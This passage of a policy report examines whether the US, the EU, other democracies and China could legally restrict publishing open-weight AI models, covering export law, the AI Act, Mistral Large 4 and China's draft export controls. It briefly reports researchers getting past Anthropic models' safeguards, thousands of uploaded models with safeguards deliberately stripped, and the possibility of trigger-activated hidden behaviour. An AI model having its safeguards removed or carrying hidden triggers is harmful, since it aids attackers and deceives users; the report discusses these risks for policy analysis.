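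Mark and Scher think a well-designed licence could survive even strict scrutiny. Their main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States, because any help could free resources for violence. A published model that helps with biological weapons would fit this reasoning fairly well, but a general fear of losing control of AI would fit it less well because judges may find the harm too speculative. Since their paper appeared, tests such as the Firefox study have given the government firmer evidence about hacking.

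The reason for a ban would matter as much as its form. According to the Lawfare article, rules that would fail include safety standards set so high that no developer can meet them. A joint project's members might be tempted to adopt a similar rule if free models were taking the project's customers. Courts recognise an interest in protecting the public from a dangerous capability, but protecting a government-backed developer from competition would be much harder to defend as a reason for restricting speech. Rivals would look for evidence of that motive in the project's founding documents.

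Foreign releases would also weaken the government's case. If an American company wanted to publish a model no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download, stopping it would protect almost nobody. A judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why the law burdened speech to so little effect. The government's argument works only for models more dangerous than those already available to download. Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo was well behind K3.1 Pro in December 2026, so a ban would have mattered mainly for stronger models that American companies had kept closed.

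### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control software that foreigners could also write. In the early 1990s it listed strong encryption as a munition. SAN reports that Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before he could post his encryption program, Snuffle, online. Companies could easily export their products only if they weakened the encryption.

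Determined users could still get strong encryption despite the controls. Printed books were exempt, so supporters of the encryption program PGP shipped its source code abroad on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies also developed strong encryption and sold it to customers whom American firms could not serve. The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they cost American exporters more as the foreign supply improved.

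In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. The department relaxed the rules much further in January 2000, when it allowed most retail products to be sold abroad and let people post source code after notifying the government. Bernstein's early court victories contributed to these changes, as did foreign competition and the needs of online commerce, but it is unclear which mattered most. This history is therefore weak evidence that a court would strike down controls on weights, and better evidence that an American government finds it hard to keep controls on its own companies while foreigners supply the same thing.

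A few skilled programmers could write a strong encryption program, but training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Fewer foreign developers can therefore replace an American release, which makes it more realistic to persuade or obstruct them. Once one of them publishes its weights, though, the weights are as easy to copy as PGP.

### What existing statutes allow

Mark and Scher conclude that a federal agency would need a new act of Congress before it could license the release of models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The most closely related existing powers concern foreign trade.

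| Legal power | What it covers | Effect on an open release by an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or releasing technology and source code to foreigners at home | Exclude published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Foreign transactions and property during a declared emergency | Bars controls on "informational materials" |
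| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weights of advanced closed models | Exempted published weights; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named closed models, including foreigners' access to them | None |
| Remote Access Security Act, a bill | Remote use of controlled items | None; a downloaded model needs no remote access |

Weights on an American company's own servers can fall under export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. Oddly, because export law excludes published software, a company may need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but may not need one to publish it worldwide.

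The AI Diffusion Rule preserved this difference by requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but, as *The Open Weight Paradox* notes, exempting published ones. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so improvements in open-weight models would have narrowed its scope. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the formal rescission came only with the chip rule of November 2026.

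The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion for published software and could narrow it without a new statute, as it has before. Its regulations kept some control over published encryption, and when it took over the rules on gun files from the State Department in 2020, it kept controls on files ready for a 3D printer, even after they are posted online. A similar exception for weights above some level of capability is probably the quickest way to restrict a domestic release. Foreigners can download anything on a public website, so the department could treat posting the weights as an export.

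A company could challenge such a rule by arguing that export law does not let the department run a licensing system for domestic publishing. It could also raise all the First Amendment objections. The export statute also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology when they decide what to control, which would make the rule harder to justify as long as Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models.

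Emergency powers are no easier to use. They have an exception for informational materials, which Congress wrote to keep trade sanctions from blocking books, films and similar works. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception to stop the first Trump administration from restricting the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Nobody knows whether it covers weights, and a judge who agreed with Rozenshtein that weights are machine instructions might rule that it does not. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at certain chokepoints.

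### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the export rules broadly, telling Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed warnings that researchers had got past the models' safeguards and reached their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so everyone lost access.

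The department cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That regulation covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

The legal difficulty is that a customer who uses Fable receives answers but never the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. It could reply that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities through its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations do not treat showing object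 code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item, but the letter did not rely on this theory.

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models were informational materials. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned a few days later with a new safety filter, which the department's AI laboratory had tested, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Restoring access removed much of what the lawsuit was about, so this dispute too may leave no precedent.

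The order would work poorly for open weights, since a company cannot switch off a model it has already published. A similar letter sent before publication would have a firmer legal basis in one respect, since handing over weights is closer to an export than letting a model answer questions is. But the company could invoke the exclusion for published software, and a court would have to decide whether the government can stop a release by acting just before the exclusion applies.

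Many companies would probably comply with a government request rather than test its legal authority. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations approved by the White House at the government's request, although no licence requirement was in force. It said that this should not become the normal way to release models. Developers want government contracts, permits and goodwill, so officials can delay a release for a while without clear authority. This pressure would work less well on a developer with few ties to Washington. Informal pressure is also a poor basis for commitments to other states, because they cannot check an informal understanding or count on the next president to keep it.

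### Whether Washington would use such a power

Most of the American industry opposed a ban. More than 200 organisations, including Amazon and Palantir, eventually signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that open weights carry real risks but rejects a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation abroad. It also asks lawmakers not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

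Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. The letter allows safeguards tied to demonstrated harms, so it does not rule out a narrow licensing law. Still, a US-led joint project would probably need several of these companies as partners, and the US government would have to ask them to accept a restriction they had publicly opposed.

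Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was less favourable to open weights. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). If he is right, better open-weight models would slow the leading companies rather than push them to advance, because they would make it harder to recover the cost of a new model. This resembles Aghion and colleagues' finding that easy copying weakens the incentive to get ahead.

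Selective measures against Chinese developers had better political prospects than a general ban. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the government to add Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Truth on the Market points out that the government cited smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models, not the publication of weights, to justify its trade and sanctions measures that month.

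A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but it does not by itself forbid Americans to download the company's models. To forbid that, the government could use an executive order on foreign threats to information and communications technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, this order is a bad fit for the action against Anthropic because the order targets imports. That focus would make it better suited to Chinese models. But the order is based on the emergency-powers act, so the exception for informational materials would again be an issue.

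Congress could avoid that problem with a statute. After the emergency measures against TikTok failed, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the app's Chinese owner to sell TikTok or leave the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, applying intermediate scrutiny and relying on the risk that China could collect Americans' data. The government could use only some of this reasoning to defend a ban on Chinese models, because a model running on an American company's own computers need not send anything to China.

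Even a lawful selective ban would do little to reduce the capabilities that open weights give attackers. The files would remain available on servers abroad, and attackers would have no reason to obey the ban. American companies could also still publish their own models. The ban might help a joint project keep its American customers, so it would do more to protect the project's revenue than to improve safety.

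Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes encouraging publication by letting the leading laboratories cooperate on security without fear of antitrust lawsuits if they publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for Congress to make risk assessments mandatory and include open-weight models in them. Both proposals involve testing before release, the part of a licensing system that faces the least opposition. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nate Moran that thezvi discussed in the summer, would require incident reporting for models selected by a capability threshold. Neither this bill nor the Remote Access Security Act would forbid publishing weights, and both lapse if Congress does not pass them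 before its term ends in January 2027.

### What a treaty would add

A joint project would presumably rest on an international agreement, in which its members might promise to control releases at home. Under American law, that promise would not be enough. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so a treaty could not make a ban lawful if the ban violated the First Amendment. Many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a higher bar than an ordinary statute formally faces.

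A treaty can let Congress pass laws that it otherwise could not. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down a similar law passed without one. This matters little for AI models, because companies distribute them across state and national borders and Congress can already regulate such commerce.

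A treaty would help the government defend a ban in court mainly by restricting foreign releases. An American ban looks ineffective while Chinese developers publish models of similar strength. If China accepted and enforced the same restriction, the government could show that blocking a release at home kept a dangerous capability out of circulation, and the law would be much easier to defend as narrowly tailored. A treaty among only the United States and its allies would not restrict Chinese developers, the largest source of strong open-weight models, and American companies could cite those developers' models in court.

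## Law and enforcement in Europe and other democracies

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The United States has no such power over published models. The AI Act, which gives the Commission this power, covers any company that offers such a model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. The Act allows developers to publish open weights without asking permission. The Commission must justify action against a particular model, and it can do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

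### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can skip the documentation if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) calls this an oversimplified view of openness, because the Act could have demanded transparent datasets in return. The developer must still publish the summary of its training data, but outsiders can't use it to check the dataset itself.

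The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for a global ban. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

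A developer can also lose the exemption by using a restrictive licence. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence is not free and open-source if some commercial users need a separate one. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral's for Large 4 both have such a condition. The exemption therefore matters mostly to developers of smaller models and is of little use to developers of the most capable open-weight models.

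A developer without the exemption has more duties but may still publish its model's weights. The duty to reduce systemic risk could sometimes amount to a ban on publishing, however. If monitoring users were the only adequate safeguard against some danger, a developer could not publish the weights and still meet that duty.

### What a recall can do

The Act defines a recall of an AI system, meaning a finished product, as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, but does not define a recall of a model. A developer that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. To comply, it could delete the files from its own pages, close its paid service and tell its customers to stop using the model. National authorities could also act against risky products that contain the model. A recall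 could remove a model from most lawful business in Europe, but anyone willing to ignore the law could keep using it.

In early 2025, two regulators restricted DeepSeek's app but not access to its model weights. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's authority got the company to suspend new downloads of the app for about two months. People in both countries could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model. The regulators were concerned about privacy, so they had little reason to act against copies that send no data to China, but a regulator worried about people using the model for hacking would have to act against those copies too.

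It would also have to deal with modified versions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) found thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, whose safeguards users had deliberately removed. Hundreds were variants of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each modified model has its own name and uploader, so an order against the original developer would not apply to it.

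### Export law and fundamental rights

European export law is even less suited to stopping a public release. The EU's dual-use regulation requires licences to export listed civilian items that also have military uses, but the list excludes software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people may pass them on with no restrictions other than copyright. The American exclusion for published software has much the same effect.

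EU member states can add their own export controls for reasons of public security, as France did in 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. France could try the same with the weights of models above a certain level of capability, without the exception for the public domain. The control would apply only to exports from the Union, but a public download page also serves users outside it. No court has decided whether a government may use export law in this way.

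Any restriction would also have to comply with the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. A limit on these freedoms must have a basis in law, leave their essence intact and serve a recognised public interest. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work, and proportionate to its benefit. Whether weights are speech matters a great deal in the United States but less in Europe, where a developer can rely on the freedom to conduct a business in either case. That freedom is weaker, however. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice said that governments may limit it in many ways in the public interest.

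It is hard for a government to show that a restriction is necessary once copies are available elsewhere. In the 1980s, British courts stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the early orders but ruled in 1991 that keeping them in force after the book had appeared in the United States violated freedom of expression, because the contents were no longer secret. The Charter protects expression at least as strongly as the European Convention on Human Rights, which that court applies. A government would therefore have a much better case for restricting the first model with a dangerous ability than for restricting later models with the same ability.

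### Five other democracies

The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India have no law designed to stop the publication of weights, and none of them appears to have stopped a release.

| Country | Closest existing power | Policy on open models |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Export licences, with an exception for the public domain; review of sensitive acquisitions | Voluntary safety tests; a fellowship to build public-service tools with open models |
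| Canada | Export permits; a bill allowing orders against dangerous AI systems lapsed in January 2025 | Public money for domestic AI; no rule against publishing |
| Japan | Export licences; the AI law of 2025 has no penalties | State-funded models, some of them built on Chinese weights |
| South Korea | Orders to stop violations of the AI law in force since January 2026 | Subsidies for national models, with open release encouraged |
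| India | Blocking of online content on security grounds | Subsidised computing for domestic developers, including open ones |

Britain used its acquisitions law in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That law works when officials can examine a particular buyer, and a model released for public download has no particular buyer. India used its blocking power against TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. In March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to obtain permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups objected.

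Some of these governments would have to restrict the kind of model their own programmes use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received state funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Such a government could support limits on the most dangerous releases, but a general ban would leave its developers without a base for their next model.

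### Mistral Large 4 as a test

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on Hugging Face on 29 October. No authority appears to have intervened. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, but a company selling access to the model itself needs a separate licence from Mistral (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). Mistral's licence has no revenue threshold, unlike Moonshot's.

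Mistral does not say in its documents whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It probably does. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days, and developers usually train a flagship model for longer.

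The Commission had 23 days between the preview and the publication of the weights. The preview had already put the model on the European market, so the Commission could arguably have asked Mistral to withhold the weights. But tests of the preview would have underestimated the final model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28 to 41 per cent. To judge a release in time, a regulator would need the version the developer meant to publish.

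Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and plans to improve its safeguards over the coming months. As Cornelißen points out, people who run the downloaded weights get those improvements only if they install a new version. In Mistral's tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. That figure applies to the model as published, and users can train the refusals away.

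Even so, the case for stopping Large 4 was weak, because other published models were about as good or better. The comparison below uses results reported by Cornelißen and Mistral.

| Test | Large 4 | Best other open model compared | Fall in the floor if Large 4 had stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) | None |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | None |
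| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 1 point |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 0.4 points |

The small lead on Terminal-Bench lasted about a week. Moonshot reported 67 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November. A measure with so little effect on safety would probably have failed the Charter's test of necessity.

France could not have used the AI Act to order Mistral to stop releasing model weights, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It would have had to persuade the Commission to act or create a national export control. If France had stopped Mistral for the sake of a joint project, the main gain would have been diplomatic. American and Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept a ban on publishing that did not apply to Mistral, and a member state that allowed releases could attract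 developers from the others.

A ban would have harmed mostly Europe. Mistral says Large 4 scored higher than any other Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Under a ban, European firms that wanted a strong model on their own servers would have had to choose a Chinese one or negotiate privately with Mistral. The company had raised three billion euros in September and presents open release as central to its strategy, so a ban might also have frightened investors or encouraged it to move.

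This would change if the United States and China also stopped their developers from publishing. The floor would then stay near Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, 21 points above Large 4. A French ban would start to have an effect when Mistral had a model above that level. France could therefore promise to stop releases above a stated capability and let Mistral continue to publish weaker models.

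### Enforcement before and after release

*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends largely on whether officials act before a model's weights are first uploaded.

Before a model is released, the authorities have to deal with only a few companies that need thousands of chips. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres in Europe, which the authorities can find and inspect. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of large models, which gives it early warning, but the Act gives it no clear power to stop a training run. A law requiring tests before publication would fill that gap. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. Özcan and colleagues point out that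 developers currently decide for themselves. OpenAI chose to run worst-case tests on gpt-oss, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

Liability could make developers more careful without a licensing system. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and cover software, including AI. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that would probably not protect a company like Mistral. But only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital that lost its data in an attack could not. A patient harmed in the attack would have to prove that a defect in the model caused the damage, and the developer would blame the attacker. Liability also has little effect on a developer with no assets in Europe.

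After release, officials can order websites to remove the files, but the files are easy to copy. A version of Large 4 compressed to half a byte per parameter is about 525 gigabytes, which a home connection of one gigabit per second can download in a little over an hour. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent need no central host, and Mistral used one to release its first model in 2023.

Tech Policy Press argues that a ban could still work, because bad actors need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and the law can reach both. It compares outlawed models to guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments ban even though some criminals still get them. The argument is strongest for casual misuse. Large 4 normally needs eight high-end chips, so few people can run it at home, and many would give up if reputable hosts refused to offer it. A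 capable criminal group could still download the weights from a file-sharing network and rent chips from a company that does not check what its customers run. A single successful attack can do great damage, so a ban that stops most users may still leave much of the danger.

### The sovereignty objection

Governments also value open weights because nobody can take them away, and the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 strengthened this argument. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) concludes that public services, defence and health care cannot rely solely on a model that another country can withdraw. It cites that summer's attack on Hugging Face as an example. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions because the safety filters of closed models could not distinguish the defenders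 from the attacker.

Control over data is a related concern. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the company could do because the records were on its servers. Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely* argues that India may be more independent with a Chinese model on Indian hardware than with an American one reached over the internet, but acknowledges that any model could contain hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Owning the weights protects a country against losing access to a model but does not guarantee that the model is trustworthy.

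A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and its developer may not publish the next one. When introducing its October piece *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the think tank CNAS (2026) described China's new draft export controls as a potential shift in the country's embrace of open models. Countries that rely on Chinese releases may keep the capability they have today and still fall behind. This risk gives France a reason to protect Mistral and smaller states a reason to join a project that promises them its future models.

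To have sovereignty, a country needs its own copy of the weights, but the weights need not be public. A joint project could answer much of the sovereignty objection by giving each member state a copy to run on its own computers, under rules that no other member could change alone. Countries outside the project would gain nothing from this, so they would still prefer public releases. Each extra copy would also add to the risk of a leak. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on a file-sharing network. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had supplied privately.

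## Government statements and actions on state-backed open releases

A country outside a joint project could adopt a spoiler strategy, paying for open releases in order to weaken the project. It would have its developers give away models close to the frontier, which would cut the rival bloc's income, win users in third countries and make any restraint by the bloc look pointless. Neither China nor the United States has announced such a plan, so the evidence has to come from what each government funds, permits and says.

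### How to recognise a sponsor

A sponsor would not have to pay for the model itself, only for the income that its developer gives up by publishing. The developer publishes if

o + s > c

where o is its yearly income if it publishes, c is its income if it keeps the weights, and s is the sponsor's payment. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion with a closed model and $1.5 billion with an open one, because publication attracts investors and cloud customers but also lets other companies host the model. Any payment above $0.5 billion is then enough. If o already exceeds c, the government pays nothing and the model comes out anyway. In that case an observer cannot tell a hostile government from an indifferent one.

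The best evidence of state backing for open releases would come from developers with a commercial reason to keep their weights private. A subsidy available only to developers that publish their weights would suggest state backing, as would officials overruling a company that wanted to keep its weights private. Financial losses are weaker evidence, because closed developers such as OpenAI also lose money. Losses would suggest state backing only if a company kept publishing when it could clearly lose less by stopping. Release dates would also be evidence if they repeatedly matched summits or a rival's announcements better than they matched the company's own schedule.

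American officials have described Chinese open models partly as dumping, the sale of goods abroad below cost to damage a foreign industry. Truth on the Market doubts that the charge would hold. Predatory pricing normally requires a way to recover early losses through higher prices later, and a laboratory that gives its models away has no obvious way to do that. This is a good argument about companies, but it does not rule out a state funding open models at a loss, because a state might be content with influence abroad or a poorer rival.

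### Chinese policy and money

Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disputes some observers' reading of this as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. He points out that the line belongs to the first of four "views" in the speech, and that the second calls for risk awareness, security and controllability. Xi closed by urging better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates back to a 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

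Chinese planning documents offer modest rewards for openness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source AI communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' records. Developers receive larger sums in other ways. Shanghai and other cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing costs, and funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in early 2025. Closed developers can also benefit from this kind of support, so it is better evidence of a policy to build up Chinese AI than of a policy to release it openly.

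China is more open about wanting to win over third countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. The same month, an industry ministry official claimed more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face at 41 per cent over a year and counts more than 200,000 models that other developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Automated systems can download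 the same file many times, so the number of derived models is probably the better measure of influence.

The developers also have their own reasons to publish. Webster mentions the investment and talent DeepSeek's success attracted, the business Qwen's users may bring to Alibaba's cloud, and the shortage of chips for serving customers directly. Moonshot's licence condition for large hosting companies also fits a commercial explanation, since a sponsor that mainly wanted to undercut American prices would let everyone host the model freely.

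Release dates are no more conclusive. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. The timing looks political, but the conference is also a natural occasion for a Chinese AI company to launch a product, and a release was due that month anyway under Moonshot's six-monthly schedule.

Dean Ball attributes China's releases partly to a normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports and partly to the unintended effect of American export controls. The first explanation is closer to a spoiler strategy, but a state can push exports without aiming to stop its rivals from slowing down. The second would make Chinese openness partly a product of American policy, and it might then fade if Chinese companies had enough chips to serve their own customers. *Just Security* argues that Beijing understood before Washington how much influence a country gains when others build on its models.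 The download figures support the claim about influence, but they would look the same if the government had only benefited from companies' own decisions.

### From private meetings to draft export controls

Alibaba provides the clearest test of whether the government is pushing for open releases. It promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max but kept two other top models closed, one released before it and one after. It had withheld the first by April 2026, apparently for business reasons. A government determined to spread free models around the world would have had good reason to object to both closed releases, but there is no public sign that it did.

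In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, an issue of his newsletter Transpacifica, Webster notes that Reuters relied on three unnamed people and that the restrictions might never take effect or might apply only to future models. He suggests watching for companies that stop publishing their best models and for open models with government-required limits.

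Alibaba has since returned to a closed model, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot filtered K3.1 Pro's training data. These actions don't prove that officials intervened. Alibaba had closed a model before, and a company may limit its model's hacking ability to protect its own reputation.

The government's formal proposal came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. Under the draft, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

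- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The first condition matters little for now because the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. If they tripled in size every year, they would reach it in almost 18 months. The second condition already covers Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and would cover Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5. The third could cover almost any leading open model, because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

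Commentators disagree about how these conditions fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies the size and ranking conditions only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treats the training data as a separate ground for control, as ChinaTalk does. The Straits Times' narrower reading would exempt any developer that kept important data out of its training.

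China's draft AI export controls would treat the same model differently depending on how it reached foreign users. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover paid access over the internet. The Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-source work, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The law firm Akin lists the technologies that nobody could export in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

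| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | No control | Shivam |
| Weights that are already public | No control | Global Times |
| New open-source work | Automatic licence on registration | Global Times |
| Running the model on the developer's own servers abroad | Counts as an export; may get an automatic licence | The Straits Times |
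| Licensing weights to a foreign customer | Registration since 16 October; a licence later if the model meets the conditions | Jincheng Tongda & Neal |
| Tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure | Prohibited above set thresholds | Akin |

If automatic licences cover the publication of weights, the draft would create a register of releases but restrict few of them. The government could still tighten the rules quickly by ending automatic approval. Depending on the thresholds, the prohibition on malicious-code tools might also cover a general model with strong hacking abilities. A company could avoid these uncertainties by selling access to its model without releasing the weights, as Alibaba now does with Qwen4-Max Preview.

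The public comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the scope as unsettled, including which activities companies have to register in the meantime. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which might mean open releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in early November, when the registration duty was already in force, so Beijing tolerated at least one release above its own proposed size limit. But the final rule would not cover weights that are already public, so companies have a reason to release models before it takes final form, and the releases of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to what companies will release in 2027.

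The reasons behind the draft also fit poorly with a spoiler strategy. ChinaTalk identifies two, the protection of intellectual property and state security, which Xi has treated as closely linked since at least 2020. A government that sees model weights as valuable national property would be reluctant to sponsor their free release. Overall, the Chinese government seems to benefit from its companies' releases more than it directs them. However, no joint project existed in 2026 for China to spoil. A project that excluded China and threatened to pull ahead would give Beijing a motive it lacked when it wrote the draft.

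### American promotion of open models

The United States has stated the strategic case for open models at least as plainly as China has. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards for business and research. It left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly, but promised to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

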